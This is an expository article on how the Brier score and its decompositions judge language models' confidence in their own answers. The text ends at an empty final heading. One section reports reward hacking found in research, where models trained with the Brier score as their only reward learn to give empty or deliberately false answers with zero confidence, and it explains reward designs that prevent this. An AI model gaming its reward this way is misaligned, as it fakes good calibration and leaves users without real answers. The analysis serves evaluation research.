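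The usual solution is to sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and use the average prediction in each bin as q. But Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the three parts then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two more terms are needed:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

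The within-bin variance is the average squared distance between each prediction and the average prediction in its bin. The within-bin covariance, which includes a factor of 2 in their formula, is positive when true answers tend to get higher predictions than false ones in the same bin. Both are zero if all predictions within each bin are the same.

Suppose the upper group of 40 predictions in the 100-answer example consisted of 20 predictions of 0.85, with 13 answers true, and 20 of 0.95, with 17 true. A bin that covers both still has an average prediction of 0.9 and 30 true answers, so the three binned parts still add up to 0.18. The actual Brier score is 0.177, because the within-bin variance adds 0.001 and the covariance subtracts 0.004. If 15 answers in each half had been true, the distinction between 0.85 and 0.95 would have been useless, the covariance would have been zero, and the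 score would have been 0.181.

Stephenson and colleagues measured the effect in 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three traditional parts added up to as much as 25% more. The extra terms were still substantial with five bins. They recommend adding these terms to resolution and calling the sum generalized resolution, because replacing each stated probability with another can't easily remove them. In their data, generalized resolution depended much less on the number of bins than ordinary resolution did.

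Siegert's method puts the extra terms in reliability instead. He compares the score of the original predictions with the score after replacing each prediction with its bin's share of true answers. Both methods add up exactly, but they disagree about how well calibrated the model is. With the 0.85 and 0.95 predictions, the possible results are:

| Method | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| No binning, with 0.85 and 0.95 as separate groups | 0.0100 | 0.0766 |
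| Binning, with the extra terms in resolution | 0.0090 | 0.0756 |
| Binning, with the extra terms in reliability | 0.0060 | 0.0726 |

Uncertainty is 0.2436 and the total is 0.177 in every row. Siegert's reliability is the lowest here because his recalibrated forecast loses the useful distinction between 0.85 and 0.95, so recalibration seems to help less than it could. With wide bins, the loss can be large enough to make reliability negative. In that case, Siegert treats the original predictions as the best available recalibration, which sets reliability to zero. A paper that reports these parts should therefore give the bins and state which part includes the extra terms.

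### Small samples distort the parts

Narrow bins reduce the within-bin terms but leave fewer answers in each bin, so chance has more effect on the observed shares. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 0.7 to ten answers, often six or eight of them will be true instead of seven. The reliability term squares these gaps, so they can't cancel out, and the model looks miscalibrated.

Through chance alone, a group with a true rate f adds an average of f(1 − f)/N to measured reliability, where N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model that says 0.9 for 40 answers and 0.2 for 60 would therefore have an average measured reliability of 0.0025 instead of zero. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its 100 answers evenly over twenty values from 0.025 to 0.975, the average would be 0.033, nearly four times the 0.009 of the overconfident model in the example. With few answers,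 a model that uses many different confidence values can look worse calibrated than one that uses two, just because it has more groups. Meyer and colleagues used 99 trivia questions, which is few enough for this to matter.

Resolution has a similar problem. Splitting a bin never lowers measured resolution, even when the split is random and adds no information, so the gain that MacKay attributes to using more bins is not necessarily a real improvement. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) found that the standard method overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty on average, while its estimate of resolution can be biased in either direction. The paper also proved that no method of estimating the three parts is free of bias, and proposed one with smaller biases.

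The same distortion makes recalibration look more useful than it is, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns. Suppose the two groups in the example are 75% and 20% true in the long run. If a developer recalibrated the model using rates estimated from 100 answers, its new score on those answers would average about 0.1675. On new answers it would average about 0.1745, because the estimated rates would be slightly wrong. The difference of 0.007 is nearly as large as the reliability the developer was trying to remove. Testing the recalibrated model on answers not used for recalibration avoids this mistake.

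Another remedy is to choose the groups from the data. Isotonic regression starts with a separate group for each stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the lower probability has a higher share of true answers. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 to four answers, and only the second and fourth are true. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the recalibrated probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

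Merging lowers reliability from 0.225, the full Brier score, to 0.1, and resolution from 0.25 to 0.125. Prati and Johari prove that neither part is ever larger with merging than with grouping by exact probability, and the parts still add up exactly to the original score. Merging would put all predictions that are the wrong way round into one group, so their resolution would be zero.

Isotonic regression assumes that answers with higher stated probabilities are at least as likely to be true. If a model's answers at 0.9 are really true less often than its answers at 0.7, the method merges them, and some of the miscalibration shows up as lower resolution. It can still fit chance patterns in a small sample. Siegert mentions logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve with few parameters, as another way to reduce overfitting. For most language-model evaluations, isotonic regression with several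 hundred answers or more seems a better default than ten fixed bins, because the result doesn't depend on the choice of bin boundaries.

### A lower score does not by itself mean better calibration

Many papers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists it as one and says lower scores mean the model is well calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, although it notes that the score also reflects accuracy.

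The description is right only at the two ends of the scale, where a score of 0 requires a reliability of 0 and a score of 1 requires a reliability of 1. A forecaster who always says 0.42 for the 100 answers is perfectly calibrated on them and scores 0.2436. The overconfident model is less well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.18, because its resolution is higher.

A simulation by Hoessly shows that predictions with different flaws can also get the same Brier score. He drew true risks uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared two sets of predictions. One set was always 0.1 too high, and the other was 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for predictions equal to the true risks. But the first set was on average 0.095 higher than the outcomes, while the second had no overall bias.

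Murphy's split explains the tie. In the first set, the added error is almost entirely miscalibration, and subtracting 0.1 from each prediction would fix it. In the second, a prediction of 0.6 covers a mixture of cases with true risks of 0.5 and 0.7. Their average risk is 0.6, so recalibration can't help. Away from the ends of the range, those predictions are well calibrated but lose resolution.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) states that the Brier score is suitable only for relative assessments of calibration, because it combines calibration with discrimination. Even a relative assessment requires the other parts of the score to stay the same, which is rarely true of two different models.

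When a developer adjusts one model's probabilities without changing its answers, a drop in the Brier score can come entirely from better calibration. Changing every 0.9 to 0.75 in the example keeps the same two groups and the same labels, so resolution and uncertainty stay the same. The whole drop from 0.18 to 0.171 is therefore an improvement in calibration on those answers.

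## How a weak model scores well by giving low probabilities

When a model judges its own answers, the base rate of correct answers is the model's accuracy, a. The uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition is therefore a(1 − a), which is also the Brier score of a model that gives every answer a probability a of being correct.

| Accuracy | Uncertainty, a(1 − a) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
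| 10% | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |

If a model can't tell its true answers from its false ones and gives its overall accuracy, p, as the probability that each answer is true, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). This score gets more than five times worse as accuracy rises from 5% to 50%. It then improves, and at 95% it is the same as at 5%. Paleka and colleagues give the same formula for questions about future events and conclude that Brier scores are not comparable across base rates. Language models that judge their own answers usually have different base rates.

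### A weak model that beats a strong one

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. The weak model gets 5 right and gives every answer a probability of 0.05. The strong model gives 50 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those are true. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.3, and 15 are true, so it is right 60% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
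|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5% | 60% |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |

The weak model's Brier score is less than a third of the strong model's, even though its probabilities don't help identify its five true answers. Someone who accepts only answers with a probability above 0.5 would get 50 answers from the strong model, 45 of them true, and none from the weak one.

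Nearly all of the weak model's squared error comes from the five answers it got right. If it had got those wrong too, its score would have fallen to 0.0025.

This lead would be very hard for the strong model to close. To match 0.0475 at 60% accuracy, a calibrated model needs a resolution of 0.1925, which is 80% of the maximum. It could achieve this by sorting its answers into a group that is 95% true and a group that is 5% true. The weak model would keep a very slight lead over the strong model even if it were badly calibrated and stated 0.37 for every answer, which is more than seven times the true rate.

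A model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a model would top any ranking based only on how well a predictor forecasts a model's success, so their ranking measure also includes the model's accuracy.

A less accurate model can also get a lower Brier score because its predictor is better. In the paper's illustration, the predictor for a system with 66% accuracy gets a Brier score of 0.132, and the predictor for a system with 50% accuracy gets 0.029. The uncertainty terms are 0.224 and 0.25, so the second predictor did much better on a harder task. A lower Brier score at lower accuracy is suspicious only if the uncertainty term is lower too.

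### Scores that did not improve with model size

Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022. They tested four language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered questions and then judged its own answers with P(True). The tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, the GSM8K maths problems, Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

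The experiments compared three ways of asking for the judgement. The first used a fixed prompt with a few worked examples and showed the model one proposed answer. The second used the same prompt but also showed five sampled answers for comparison. The third kept the sampled answers but replaced the fixed prompt with 20 worked examples from the task itself, and it got the best Brier score on every task.

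Larger models were much better at the tasks, and in almost all cases they were also better at judging their answers. But on arithmetic, HumanEval and GSM8K, the Brier scores did not improve with model size as expected. Kadavath and colleagues explain that the smaller models got almost everything wrong on these tasks, so they could reach a very low Brier score just by giving every answer a P(True) near 0. They add that the small models' good calibration on these tasks is trivial for the same reason. Replacing the Brier score with a calibration measure would therefore not have solved the problem.

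A different comparison did show progress. Answers that a model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

The explanation is convincing, but it requires the small models to give low probabilities, which they don't do automatically. Without worked examples from the task, P(True) was typically close to 0.5, which gives a score of about 0.25 at any accuracy. The 20 examples probably lowered the small models' probabilities. If almost all of a model's answers are wrong, almost all of its worked examples will end in "False", which is a strong hint about the base rate. This fits the paper's finding that adding examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC.

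### Tasks where the Brier score and AUROC disagree

The P(IK) results have the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would get a question right, first on TriviaQA alone and then on every task except GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
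| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After the broader training, GSM8K has the worst AUROC of the five tasks but a better Brier score than TriviaQA. A footnote in the paper calls the GSM8K scores "somewhat misleading" because they mostly reflect problems that the model gets wrong and gives a low P(IK). A problem counted as known if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts, and few GSM8K problems met that threshold. If the share of known problems was below about 14%, predicting that share for every problem would have scored better than the model's 0.121.

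Poor calibration, as well as the base rate, can make the AUROC and Brier score in the table disagree. With training on TriviaQA alone, arithmetic has the best AUROC but a worse Brier score than Python functions, mostly because of poor calibration. The broader training raised the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.987 but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042.

Low probabilities give a good Brier score only if the model is usually wrong. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0 gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On Lambada, the predictor trained on TriviaQA gave low probabilities to nearly all questions and got the worst Brier score in the table, 0.431.

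AUROC and the Brier score agreed when the predictors were scored on the same labels. Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models of similar ability, A and B, and trained each to predict which questions B would get right. The predictor built from B did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.872 and a Brier score of 0.144, compared with 0.846 and 0.158 for the one built from A. At predicting which questions A would get right, the two were nearly tied on both measures.

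### Low accuracy without low probabilities

Many models that are usually wrong don't benefit from their low base rate, because they are overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on Python tasks. Yang and colleagues show that if a model's confidence doesn't adapt to its accuracy, its score instead varies linearly with accuracy.

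*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an example from November in which a frontier model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 0.5 and almost four times the 0.093 it would have got by always stating 0.103.

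But its AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates did contain useful information. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it rated between 0.80 and 0.89 and only two of the 42 it rated between 0.50 and 0.59, so its estimates could help a mathematician decide what to try first.

Even without the overconfidence, being able to pick out promising problems would barely improve the Brier score, because so few conjectures were solved. Replacing each estimate with the share of conjectures solved in its band would lower the score to about 0.083, only 0.010 better than giving every conjecture a probability of 0.103. With only nine successes, part of that gain is probably chance.

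Above 50% accuracy, the uncertainty term favours the more accurate model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester with 70.5% accuracy scored 0.105 and placed in the top three. Always stating 0.705 would have scored 0.208, so low accuracy can't explain the tester's low score. Some of the improvement over that constant forecast may have come from recognising the type of question, since the tester got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of those in the "unknowable" category.

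### Two meanings of hedging

In forecasting research, hedging means reporting a probability that you don't believe, as in Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008). The weak model in the example isn't hedging in this sense. A strictly proper score penalises hedging. If the strong model estimated a 0.9 chance that an answer was true but reported 0.05, its expected score on that answer would be 0.81 instead of 0.09.

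In everyday language, hedging can also mean expressing low confidence, which may be honest. The weak model's answers are true 5% of the time, so it should report 0.05. Reporting 0.5 would worsen its score from 0.0475 to 0.25, and reporting 0.9 would worsen it to 0.77. This is how a proper score should work, since a model that is nearly always wrong is much less dangerous when it reports low confidence than when it reports high confidence.

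The weak model's low probabilities are appropriate, and its 0.05 is good information for someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. But its low Brier score is misleading for someone choosing between the two models. It would be a mistake to rank the weak model above the strong one and conclude that it is better at judging its answers, because its failures are just easier to predict.

Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help, because the weak model still scores better, with 0.199 against 0.468. A score that gives no credit for stating the same number every time may not be proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score "equitable" if all constant forecasts have the same expected score, and they prove that a large class of scores can't be both equitable and proper.

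The proof is short. Let S₀(p) and S₁(p) be the penalties for forecasting p when the label is 0 and when it is 1. If the base rate is π, someone who always forecasts p has an expected penalty of:

(1 − π)S₀(p) + πS₁(p)

For a score to be equitable, this must be the same for every p, so its slope must be zero everywhere. The ratio of the slopes of S₀ and S₁ must then be −π/(1 − π), which is fixed. For a score to be proper, the same ratio must be −p/(1 − p), which changes with p. No score that averages a separate penalty for each forecast can therefore be both.

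Jolliffe and Stephenson think that being proper matters more. That seems right for language models too, because a score that gave no credit for an honest probability of 0.05 would remove a good reason to report that an answer is probably wrong. They suggest checking whether a forecaster beats the best possible unskilled forecast, which is close to the idea behind skill scores.

### When a false answer scores better than a good guess

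A strictly proper score makes it optimal to state an honest probability for a fixed answer, but a chatbot also chooses its answer. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to Thomas Jefferson having been the third president. If it answers "Thomas Jefferson" and states 0.6, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it answers "Barack Obama" and states 0, its score is 0, which is perfect. Both probabilities are honest, but a model optimized only for its Brier score would give the false answer.

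Models do learn to do this in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. It got 63% right. They then trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00. This is a clear example of Hoessly's warning that a Brier score of 0 may indicate a serious error rather than a perfect model.

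Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the same result with a 3-billion-parameter model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The model solved 0.03% of the easy problems in the maths dataset BigMath after training on the Brier score alone, compared with 95.4% after training that rewarded only correct answers.

The incentive disappears if the reward can't influence the answer. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have got by always stating a confidence of 0.62.

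A model that forecasts future events doesn't choose them either, which is why Turtel and colleagues could train forecasters on the Brier score alone without a collapse. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also reports that training on the Brier score improved both the calibration and the resolution of a model's forecasts.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

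Damani and colleagues remove the incentive by adding a point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, and its reward is correctness minus the Brier loss:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer is true with probability t, the expected value of y is t, and the expected squared error is (q − t)² + t(1 − t), as before. The expected reward is therefore:

t − (q − t)² − t(1 − t) = t² − (q − t)²

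Reporting q = t is still the best policy, and it gives an expected reward of t². Since t² increases with t, the model now does best by giving the answer most likely to be true.

| Chance that the answer is true | Expected reward, Brier loss only | Expected reward, correctness minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

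"Thomas Jefferson" with a probability of 0.6 now earns 0.36 on average, while "Barack Obama" with a probability of 0 still earns nothing.

If the Brier loss gets too much weight, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than a best guess. If the weight is k and the answer has probability t of being correct, an honest model's expected reward is t − kt(1 − t). Tan and colleagues show that the incentive to answer correctly is guaranteed only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, the expected reward is t(2t − 1), which is negative for any t between 0 and 0.5. A best guess with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given a probability of 0 would earn 0.

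They tested this on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, which makes many questions hard to answer.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With twice the Brier loss, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. One would expect this if the model gave up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong.

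Other datasets fit the theory less well. On BigMath, doubling the Brier loss barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems, where the model was right only about 32% of the time. On another maths dataset, DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise solve 53% of the time. So the theory shows which rewards are risky, but it can't yet predict when a model will exploit one.

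The logarithmic score is riskier because its penalty has no upper limit. If the reward is correctness minus the logarithmic loss, an answer known to be false earns more on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being true. Damani and colleagues tested this reward on a toy task in which a model sees up to five random draws and guesses the next one from five options. The model soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its Brier score was 0.00. With the Brier version of the reward, the model guessed right 34.4% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.22, so a leaderboard sorted by Brier score would rank it below the model with zero accuracy.

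This collapse doesn't always happen. Damani and colleagues' model kept an accuracy of 59.5% on HotpotQA with the logarithmic version, while the smaller model in Tan and colleagues' experiments lost most of its correct answers on the modified dataset. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic loss to about 0.19 prevented this drop in accuracy.

### Results of training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues' main experiment compared the combined reward with ordinary training on correctness. These are the HotpotQA results.

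| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The two trained models have almost the same accuracy, so their uncertainty terms are almost equal (0.233 and 0.235), and the base rate can't explain the difference in their Brier scores. A model with 63% accuracy scores 0.37 if it gives a probability of 1 for every answer. Giving 0.63 every time would reduce that score to 0.233. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing overconfidence, and a smaller part from better discrimination, which also shows in the AUROC. On six datasets that the models had not trained on, the average Brier score was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with the correctness reward alone.

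Several papers from 2026 build on this reward, and some find weaknesses in it. Wang and colleagues point out that the model can learn only from confidence values it states during training. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained this way still give mostly the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers. But Damani and colleagues' charts show a wide spread of values, so the clustering may depend on the model and the data. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

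*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, raises another problem. A correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with that confidence. The paper therefore tries giving the Brier loss a weight of one third. On questions that a model can hardly ever answer, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward with the full Brier loss, but 0.07 with the reduced one. The reduced weight gives a weak model much more to gain from trying.

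One could also use the combined reward to compare finished models, and Tan and colleagues include its average among their measures. The average is accuracy minus the Brier score, so the weak model in the example gets 0.0025 and the strong one 0.45. This ranks them correctly, but accuracy can easily outweigh the quality of the predictions. A model that is right half the time and gives a probability of 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one gets 0.5. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.8 gets 0.64, even though its probabilities don't distinguish true answers from false ones.

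## How accuracy changes the score of overconfident models, and whether matching removes the effect

A weak model can get a low Brier score by giving its answers low probabilities. But most language models give high probabilities, and among these, a more accurate model gets a lower score because fewer of its confident answers are false, even if it is no better at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

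### A model that always gives the same probability

Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of q, and a share a of its answers are true. The earlier formula for the expected score, with a in place of t, gives:

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

For a fixed q, this is a straight line in a. It slopes down if q is above 0.5 and up if q is below 0.5.

| Accuracy | Always 0.9 | Always 0.5 | Always 0.1 |
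|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

At q = 0.9, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% cuts the score from 0.41 to 0.17 with no change in the model's confidence. At q = 0.1, the same gain in accuracy worsens the score from 0.41 to 0.65.

Part of the improvement at 0.9 is a real gain in calibration. In Murphy's split, reliability falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A stated 0.9 is much less misleading when 80% of the answers are true than when only 50% are. But the model achieved this by answering better, and its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The lower score is a fair guide to how far to trust the number 0.9, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model has become better at judging its own answers.

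### When confidence varies between answers

Yang and colleagues extend the formula to models that give different probabilities to different answers. They assume that two models have the same spread of confidence on their true answers and the same spread on their false answers, and differ only in accuracy. Write L₁ for the average squared error on true answers and L₀ for the average on false ones. The score is again a straight line in accuracy:

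Brier score = aL₁ + (1 − a)L₀ = L₀ + a(L₁ − L₀)

If the confidence has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² on true answers, and μ₀ and σ₀² on false ones, then:

L₁ = (1 − μ₁)² + σ₁²

L₀ = μ₀² + σ₀²

Higher accuracy lowers the score whenever L₁ is smaller than L₀. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.9 on true answers, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.7 on false answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then L₁ is 0.02 and L₀ is 0.53, so the score falls from 0.275 at 50% accuracy to 0.122 at 80%.

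Yang and colleagues think real models easily meet this condition, because they are more confident when they are right but still quite confident when they are wrong. This fairly describes most chatbots, but a cautious model can fail to meet the condition. If a model always gives a probability of 0.4 to its true answers and 0.1 to its false ones, L₁ is 0.36 and L₀ is 0.01, and the same gain in accuracy worsens the score from 0.185 to 0.29.

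They prove a similar result for ECE when the models are overconfident in every group of predictions. ECE then equals average confidence minus accuracy, and in the first example it falls from 0.30 to 0.06.

The assumption of equal spreads is strong, because two models with equal spreads and different accuracies can't both be calibrated unless they only ever give probabilities of 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given confidence is true are a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, multiplied by how much more common that confidence is among true answers than among false ones. If the spreads stay fixed while accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, these odds quadruple at every level of confidence. Where half the answers used to be true, 80% now are, so a model that was calibrated before is now underconfident. Yang and colleagues present the assumption as a limiting case and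 do not claim that real models differ only in accuracy, but one of their remedies depends on a very similar assumption.

### Three ways to match accuracy

Their framework, called ACE, compares two models in three ways.

1. **Same outcomes.** Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If there are R of the first kind and W of the second, both models have an accuracy of R/(R + W) on the questions that remain, and the Brier scores cover only those.
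2. **Reweighting.** Keep every answer, but weight the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the other's. If the accuracies are a_A and a_B, with a_A higher, each true answer from A gets a weight of a_B/a_A and each false one gets (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A). A's score becomes a_B L₁ + (1 − a_B)L₀, where L₁ and L₀ are A's own average errors.
3. **Shared pool.** Collect the answers of both models and have each model give a probability e for every answer in the pool. The score is the average of (e − y)² over the pool, where y is the label.

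Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the reweighted score by default, because it uses all the answers. They suggest same-outcome matching as a check and the shared pool as a diagnostic.

### How often the ranking changed

The experiments covered 14 configurations of open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families. These formed eight pairs. Three compared a small model with a large one, and five compared the same model with more and less reasoning. The questions came from two factual datasets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, and three reasoning datasets, GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. The experiments measured each model's confidence in three ways: as a stated number, as P(True), and as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the first.

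Over the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. More accurate models tended to have lower ECE. The paper reports no equivalent figure for the Brier score. The correlation alone doesn't show that accuracy distorts the comparison, because we would see the same pattern if stronger models were also better at judging their answers.

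The rankings give more direct evidence. One of the clearest cases is Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, with stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw Brier score | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 0.312 | 0.257 | 0.312 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.7% | 0.205 | 0.267 | 0.387 | 0.183 |

The larger model has the better Brier score on the raw comparison and on the shared pool, but its score is slightly worse on questions where both models had the same outcome and clearly worse after reweighting. Its raw and reweighted scores imply an average squared error of about 0.035 on true answers and 0.64 on false ones. A model that gave every false answer a probability of 0.8 would also have an error of 0.64 on them. The larger model was therefore badly overconfident when it was wrong, but this is hard to see in its raw score because it was wrong less often.

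The 720 comparisons covered two measures, three ways of getting confidence and three ways of matching. The ranking reversed in 265 of them, or 37%. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of those reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. In individual settings, the share of reversals ranged from 0% to 53% for comparisons between small and large models, and reached 65% for comparisons between more and less reasoning.

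Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies differed by less than 0.1. Above that they were common, but they did not keep increasing as the gap widened. The gap matters because reweighting raises the stronger model's score by (a_A − a_B)(L₀ − L₁). For Qwen2.5-72B this is 0.303 × 0.60 = 0.18, enough to reverse its lead of 0.107.

The same pattern appeared with partial credit. On the programming benchmark APPS, where the label is the share of tests a program passes, Qwen2.5-72B's Brier score was 0.063 better than the 7B model's before reweighting and 0.098 worse after it.

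Some of the published scores look wrong. For GPT-OSS 20B against 120B, the matched scores are the same as those for high against low reasoning effort, although they should depend on which models are paired. For Llama 3.1 70B on FreshQA, reweighting changes the accuracy by 0.172 but the stated-confidence Brier score by 0.184. The score can't change by more than the accuracy does, because L₀ − L₁ can't be more than 1, so the raw and reweighted scores must come from different sets of answers.

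Without the GPT-OSS pair, two size comparisons remain, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each on five datasets. The table shows in how many of these ten cases the larger model had the better Brier score.

| Source of confidence | Raw | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 10 | 5 | 5, with 2 ties | 10 |
| P(True) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement between samples | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0, with 2 ties |

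For stated confidence and P(True), the larger models lose much of their lead under the two methods that select or weight answers by whether they were right. On the shared pool, they do as well as on the raw score. These counts of reversals show only how often two methods disagree. We can use a small example with known answers to determine whether the raw ranking or the matched one is mistaken.

### Reweighting can rank a miscalibrated model first

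Suppose model A gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Model B gives every answer 0.6 and is right 50% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Neither model's probabilities distinguish its true answers from its false ones.

The raw scores are 0.09 for A and 0.26 for B. To reweight A to 50% accuracy, each true answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each false answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Its score becomes:

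0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

A now scores worse than B, although only A is calibrated. The reweighting in effect keeps A's predictions at 0.9 but lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%. A model as well calibrated as A would predict 0.5 at that accuracy.

The result also depends on which model we reweight. If we reweight B to 90% accuracy instead, it scores 0.18 and A wins with 0.09. At a common accuracy of t, A scores 0.81 − 0.8t and B scores 0.36 − 0.2t, so A wins only if t is above 0.75. Always matching to the weaker model, as Yang and colleagues do, therefore puts the stronger one at a disadvantage. Even if B said 0.5, so that both models were perfectly calibrated before matching, B would score 0.25 and A 0.41 at B's accuracy.

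In this example, same-outcome matching ranks the models correctly. Both models are right on at least 83% of the remaining questions, however their mistakes overlap, so A still scores better. But the method can fail in the same way. Suppose A says 0.8 and is right on 80 of 100 questions, while B says 0.7 and is right on 50 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Matching removes the 30 questions that only A got right, leaving 50 that both got right and 20 that both got wrong. A scores 0.211 on these and B scores 0.204. B gets the better score even though A is calibrated and B is overconfident by 20 points, because matching removed 30 of A's correct answers and none of its wrong ones.

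Yang and colleagues consider the questions that both models got wrong especially informative, since a stronger model that is more confident on them may have a worse form of overconfidence. But A would also be more confident than B on those questions. A calibrated model that can't detect its own mistakes gives them the same probability as its other answers, so higher average confidence on shared mistakes doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

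### The forecaster's dilemma

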